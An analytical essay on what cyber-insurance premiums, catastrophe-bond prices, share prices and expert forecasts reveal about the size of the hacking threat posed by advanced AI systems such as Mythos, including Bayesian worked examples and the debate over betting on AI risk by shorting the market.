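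Now suppose that a large threat would already have produced heavy claims. Insurers rarely cut prices after heavy claims, so the chance of a fall might be 0.1. The odds of a large threat then drop to 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.17 to 1, which is a probability of about 14%. Even 0.1 may be too high, because US rates rose in every quarter of 2021 and 2022, after ransomware claims had reached insurers.

| Chance of a large threat before the fall | After a fall, if claims would not show it yet | After a fall, if claims would show it by now |
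|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 14% |
| 90% | 88% | 60% |

Which column applies depends on the kind of attack. Criminals have used weaker AI tools for years, and if those tools had multiplied successful attacks on insured companies, the claims would have arrived by now. Falling rates are therefore fairly strong evidence that this has not happened. The evidence on systems like Mythos is still early. US rates took three quarters to rise noticeably after ransomware claims jumped, so even if attacks using such systems had begun in April 2026, a noticeable rise would not have been due until early 2027.

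A reader who is unsure which column applies can split the large-threat case in two, according to whether the threat would already have reached insurers. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a large threat would have done so.

| Possibility | Before the fall | Chance of a fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small threat | 50% | 0.6 | 60% |
| Large threat, not yet in claims | 37.5% | 0.5 | 37.5% |
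| Large threat, already in claims | 12.5% | 0.1 | 2.5% |

The fall in premiums nearly rules out heavy losses already occurring, but with these numbers it does not change the probability that a large threat is still to come.

Marsh's thirteen quarterly falls are not independent evidence, because they have common causes, mainly plentiful capital, and Marsh's year-on-year figures overlap. If they were independent, multiplying the odds by 0.83 thirteen times would cut the chance of a large threat from 50% to 9%. But if each fall after the first has a 0.9 chance of happening when the threat is small and a 0.88 chance when it is large, all thirteen together reduce the chance of a large threat only to 39%.

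By the same rule, the absence of a fall can raise one's estimate of the threat. If the chance of a fall is 0.6 under a small threat and 0.5 under a large one, the chance of no fall is 0.4 under a small threat and 0.5 under a large one. Seeing no fall then raises the probability of a large threat from 50% to 56%. US rates were flat in the third quarter of 2026, and anyone who counts the worldwide fall as mild reassurance should count that as equally mild cause for worry.

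For attacks so large that caps or bankruptcy would limit what insurers paid, premiums are almost as likely to fall if the threat is large as if it is small. If those chances are 0.59 and 0.6, a fall lowers the probability that the threat is large from 50% to 49.6%.

### The size of the market, and insurers' shares

Cowen has also used market figures other than rates. On Marginal Revolution, he noted that Munich Re's forecast of $28 billion in premiums by 2030 is almost double the present total, and suggested that overall cyber costs might very roughly double too. He cited Aon's forecast that generative AI will be involved in nearly 20% of cyberattacks by 2027, and concluded that the resulting sums were very high but "not the end of life as we know it". He acknowledged that these figures were industry estimates, not prices, and offered a gloomier reading in which costs keep growing by 13%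 a year until the economy can no longer bear them.

New customers could account for most of that growth, which weakens the inference. Premiums also grew faster in the past. They rose from $3.9 billion in 2017 to about $15.3 billion in 2024, or roughly 22% a year, according to figures from the investment manager Man Group reported by Artemis, a news service on catastrophe bonds. If premiums tracked costs, a forecast of 13% would mean that hacking was about to get worse more slowly than it did before AI could do much of it. Munich Re could have made the same forecast whether the threat was small or large, so the forecast hardly changes the odds of either.

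In September, Cowen turned to share prices. Marginal Revolution's *How are the market valuations for the U.S* (2026) quotes a calculation by OpenAI's GPT Pro for 1 May to 3 September 2026. One fund of American insurers' shares rose 12.0% and another, which weights companies more equally, rose 14.1%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 7.3%.

The comparison begins after the Mythos announcement in April, so it leaves out investors' first reaction to the news. The funds also hold life insurers, which don't pay for hacking, and cyber policies bring in only about 1% of American insurers' premiums. American insurers' cyber claims came to about $4 billion in 2025, so if investors had fully believed Dimon's tenfold warning and applied it to claims, they would have expected another $36 billion in claims a year. That is about 3% of the surplus capital of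 property and casualty insurers, and reinsurers would bear around half of it. Insurers could then raise their prices at the next renewal, and frightened customers would probably buy more cover. So investors could expect much more hacking and still have good reasons to buy these shares.

### Bonds that investors lose in a catastrophe

Investors in *catastrophe bonds* bet on extreme events more directly. An insurer arranges for a special company to sell the bonds and keep the proceeds as collateral. If the insurer's losses from an event pass a stated level, the company hands some or all of the collateral to the insurer. Until then, investors earn interest on the collateral and a yearly payment for taking the risk, called the *spread*.

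Insurers first sold cyber versions of these bonds in 2023. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) gives the terms of one that Beazley arranged in December 2025, four months before Mythos.

| Class | Size | Beazley losses that the class helps cover | Modelled chance of any payout per year | Modelled expected loss per year | Spread | Spread ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
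| A | $140 million | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $100 million | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $60 million | $500 million to $600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

These bond prices have two advantages over an insurance premium. The bonds run to the end of 2028, so investors had to consider three years of hacking, and they cover only attacks large enough to cost a single insurer half a billion dollars. Investors did not seem worried. Beazley sought $200 million and raised $300 million, and the spread on the riskiest class ended up below the range it first offered.

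The spreads are still consistent with a wide range of beliefs about the risk. An investor who privately thought the Class A risk was three times what the modellers calculated would expect to lose about 2.5% a year and earn 7%. Part of the spread also compensates investors for things other than expected losses. S&P Global notes that claims can develop slowly after an incident, so investors may have to wait a long time for their collateral. Cyber bonds were also unfamiliar, and in 2024 a manager at the fund company Plenum told Artemis that the spreads might include a "novelty premium", and that the existing bonds were all trading above face value. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, also quoted by Artemis, said around the start of 2026 that this premium was steadily eroding. A lower spread may therefore mean only that investors have got used to the product.

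The most important comparison would be between prices before and after Mythos, but the market has produced almost nothing to compare. Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) reported in September that insurers had sold no new cyber bonds of the standard kind to large investors that year. The only new cyber bond was a $35 million one from the reinsurer Hannover Re that pays out after major cloud outages. Brittany Baker of CyberCube told Artemis that investors wanted more bonds than insurers were offering. S&P Global agrees that insurers had little need to sell them, because ordinary reinsurance was plentiful and cheap.

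Holders of the older bonds could also worry about AI without expecting to lose money. Man Group argued in July that these bonds should be well insulated from Mythos, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* (2026), because each event has to pass a high threshold by itself. An increase in ordinary break-ins would not trigger them. A large Microsoft 365 outage in November did not trigger them either. Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reported an estimate that the outage would cost all cyber insurers together between $100 million and $1 billion, whereas Beazley's bonds start to pay when Beazley alone has lost $500 million.

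On 23 November, Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026) announced a new sale of the standard kind, Beazley's first since Mythos, which should be priced soon. Its spread will be hard to interpret alone, because spreads on catastrophe bonds of all kinds were falling. Evans' *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November* (2026) reported that they declined over the month despite a slight rise in the last week. If Beazley's new spreads are lower than last year's by about as much as those on hurricane bonds, investors' view of hacking has probably not changed. If they are level or higher while hurricane spreads have dropped, investors are charging more for cyber risk relative to hurricane risk, and this would be the best evidence yet from people with money at stake that Mythos worried them.

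### How much extra damage forecasters expect

Cowen has also asked for estimates of the damage as a share of GDP. Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* cites an estimate of about $100 billion a year in extra costs worldwide, a 20% increase. That $100 billion is less than a tenth of one percent of world output. Cowen called the estimate realistic, but "rather modest" next to the anxiety he was seeing.

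A 20% increase that comes to $100 billion implies present costs of about $500 billion, which is the central estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), a technical report from the research organisation GovAI. The estimate consists of $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in businesses' losses and response costs, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. The 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total excludes stolen intellectual property, damage to reputations and harm to national security, according to *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a summary of the same work.

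GovAI uses the 20% increase to show how little extra cybercrime AI would have to cause to cross the damage thresholds used in AI risk management. If Cowen's figure comes from the same calculation, it describes how much harm would count as severe, not how much to expect.

Either way, an increase of that size would barely affect insurance prices. A 20% rise in the roughly $7.5 billion that insurers pay out each year would add $1.5 billion and lift the loss ratio from 50% to 60%. The American loss ratio has already risen by about that much since 2023 without ending the soft market. So we cannot tell from falling premiums whether there is no extra damage or the $100 billion that Cowen finds plausible.

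Premiums reflect forecasts of rare, severe attacks even less clearly. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, another GovAI report, describes a small survey of security experts and forecasters in 2025, before Mythos, about worms, which are malicious programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. The researchers asked how the danger would change if AI made elite hacking skills widely available. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

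If the chance of such a worm rose from 2% to 6% a year, and insurers would pay $3 billion of the damage, as they did after NotPetya, their expected claims would rise by $120 million a year (4% of $3 billion). That is less than 1% of worldwide cyber premiums, so an underwriter could agree with every respondent in the survey and still quote almost the same price.

Forecasts over longer periods leave even more room. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 70%. Spread evenly over the period, these forecasts give a chance of 4% to 5% a year. The event need not involve hacking, so only part of that risk could reach a cyber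 insurer.

### The dispute over shorting the market

Cowen argues that if AI were really so dangerous, worried people would bet on it. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, he recommends keeping most of one's savings in shares and spending $5,000 to $10,000 a year on *put options* that are far out of the money. These options give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price far below today's, so they are cheap and pay only after a crash. He thinks most of the bad scenarios include some great but survivable calamity, during which the owner could cash in. Since few worried people buy these puts, Cowen suspects that deep down they don't expect things to go so badly.

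Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who had explained why he didn't short the market. Chivers thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, so betting on a fall would usually lose money. He also thinks there is a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, which would make the winnings useless.

Chivers's reply works for the two extremes but not for the outcomes between them. An attack that closed the banks for a month would leave plenty of people alive to collect. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* makes the same point in support of Cowen. Investors make money when others come round to an unpopular view, so anyone who thinks the rest of the world will see the danger before the end should be willing to keep buying long-dated puts. The only worriers this doesn't apply to are those who believe either that the disaster will come with little warning or that markets will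 stay high until it does. Some do, but Cowen's argument is a fair test for those who expect a long, visible decline.

The price of the puts also matters. Suppose a $1 put pays $15 if the market crashes within a year, and traders estimate the chance of a crash at 5%. The buyer expects to get back 75 cents. Someone who thinks AI adds another 1% chance of a crash each year, or about 10% over a decade, expects 90 cents and could sensibly decline the bet. If AI adds 2% a year, the expected payout is $1.05 and the put is worth buying. Cowen could answer that the put should be treated as insurance, which people buy knowing that they will lose money on average. Companies with cyber policies get back only about 50 cents in claims for each dollar of premium. But insurance is worth that price only if the payout would help, and someone worried about AI may reasonably prefer to spend $10,000 a year on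 reducing the danger.

Matthew Yglesias offered a different reply in his newsletter Slow Boring. The people he knows who worry about AI safety have given him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Some recommend large purchases of out-of-the-money *calls* on index funds. Cowen had dismissed long positions as easy bets, since a person can be wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares. This is true of Nvidia shares, but the calls expire worthless unless the market rises sharply. People who buy them are risking money on the belief that AI will change the economy very fast. This shows that they mean that part of what they say, but it is not evidence that they are right about the danger.

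The stock market as a whole is a poor gauge of the threat from hacking alone. Even GovAI's full $500 billion estimate for cybercrime is less than half a percent of world output. If that figure doubled while AI raised company profits, share prices could easily rise, and someone who had predicted the doubling and bought put options on the market would lose money.

### Observations that would separate the possibilities

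Falling rates are weak evidence that the threat is small, partly because rates can also fall when the threat is large but defences are keeping up, or when it is large and insurers are slow to notice. Other observations would better distinguish these three situations.

| Observation | Small threat | Large threat, defences keeping up | Large threat, insurers slow to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that begin with a newly discovered software flaw | Steady | Steady | Rising |
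| Prices quoted to new customers during the year | Follow capital | Follow capital | Jump before renewals do |
| Caps and exclusions for widespread attacks | Little change | Little change | Tighten once insurers notice |
| Reinsurance | Cheap | Cheap, with more questions about security | Cheap, then suddenly scarce |
| Losses of uninsured companies | Steady | Rising where defences are weak | Rising everywhere |
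| Spending on defence | Grows with the economy | Grows much faster | Lags behind attacks |

Claims sorted by method of attack would be the most useful figures. Investigators can often tell whether a hacker came in through a stolen password, a deceived employee or a software flaw, even when they can't tell whether the hacker used AI. Systems like Mythos should mainly increase break-ins through software flaws. If those doubled while break-ins through stolen passwords stayed level, that would be clearer evidence of AI's effect than any change in total claims. The other two methods would also serve as a control for things that affect all claims, such as the number of customers or the cost of lawyers.

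Insurers can change their quotes to new customers at any time, so a gap between those quotes and renewal prices would show up months before a change in an annual comparison like Marsh's. They could change policy wording as quickly. S&P Global reports that some insurers have been widening their cover for outages at customers' suppliers, which adds to the losses that could strike many customers at once. If insurers suddenly narrowed that cover and lowered their caps on losses involving shared software, it would suggest that they had become worried about widespread attacks, even if the rate stayed the same.

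Spending on defence is the figure most likely to show whether the threat is small or defenders are holding back a large one, because claims and premiums look the same in both cases. It can mislead, since companies may overreact to warnings, and a security firm's sales are weak evidence that its products work. Losses among uninsured companies provide a useful check. GovAI based its business figure on a nationally representative survey by the British government, which asks companies about attacks whether or not they have insurance. If AI attacks are growing and good defences are stopping them, companies with poor defences should report more losses while insurers' customers do not.

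Reinsurers see claims from many insurers at once, and S&P Global expects them to have the most influence over whether rates recover gradually or after heavy losses. Before the 1 January 2026 renewals, Gallagher Re described cyber reinsurance capacity as "more-than-adequate", and S&P still found terms moderately softer in mid-2026. The 1 January 2027 renewals will be the first on that date since Mythos. If reinsurers lower their caps or take smaller shares while property reinsurance stays cheap, a general shortage of capital could not explain the change.
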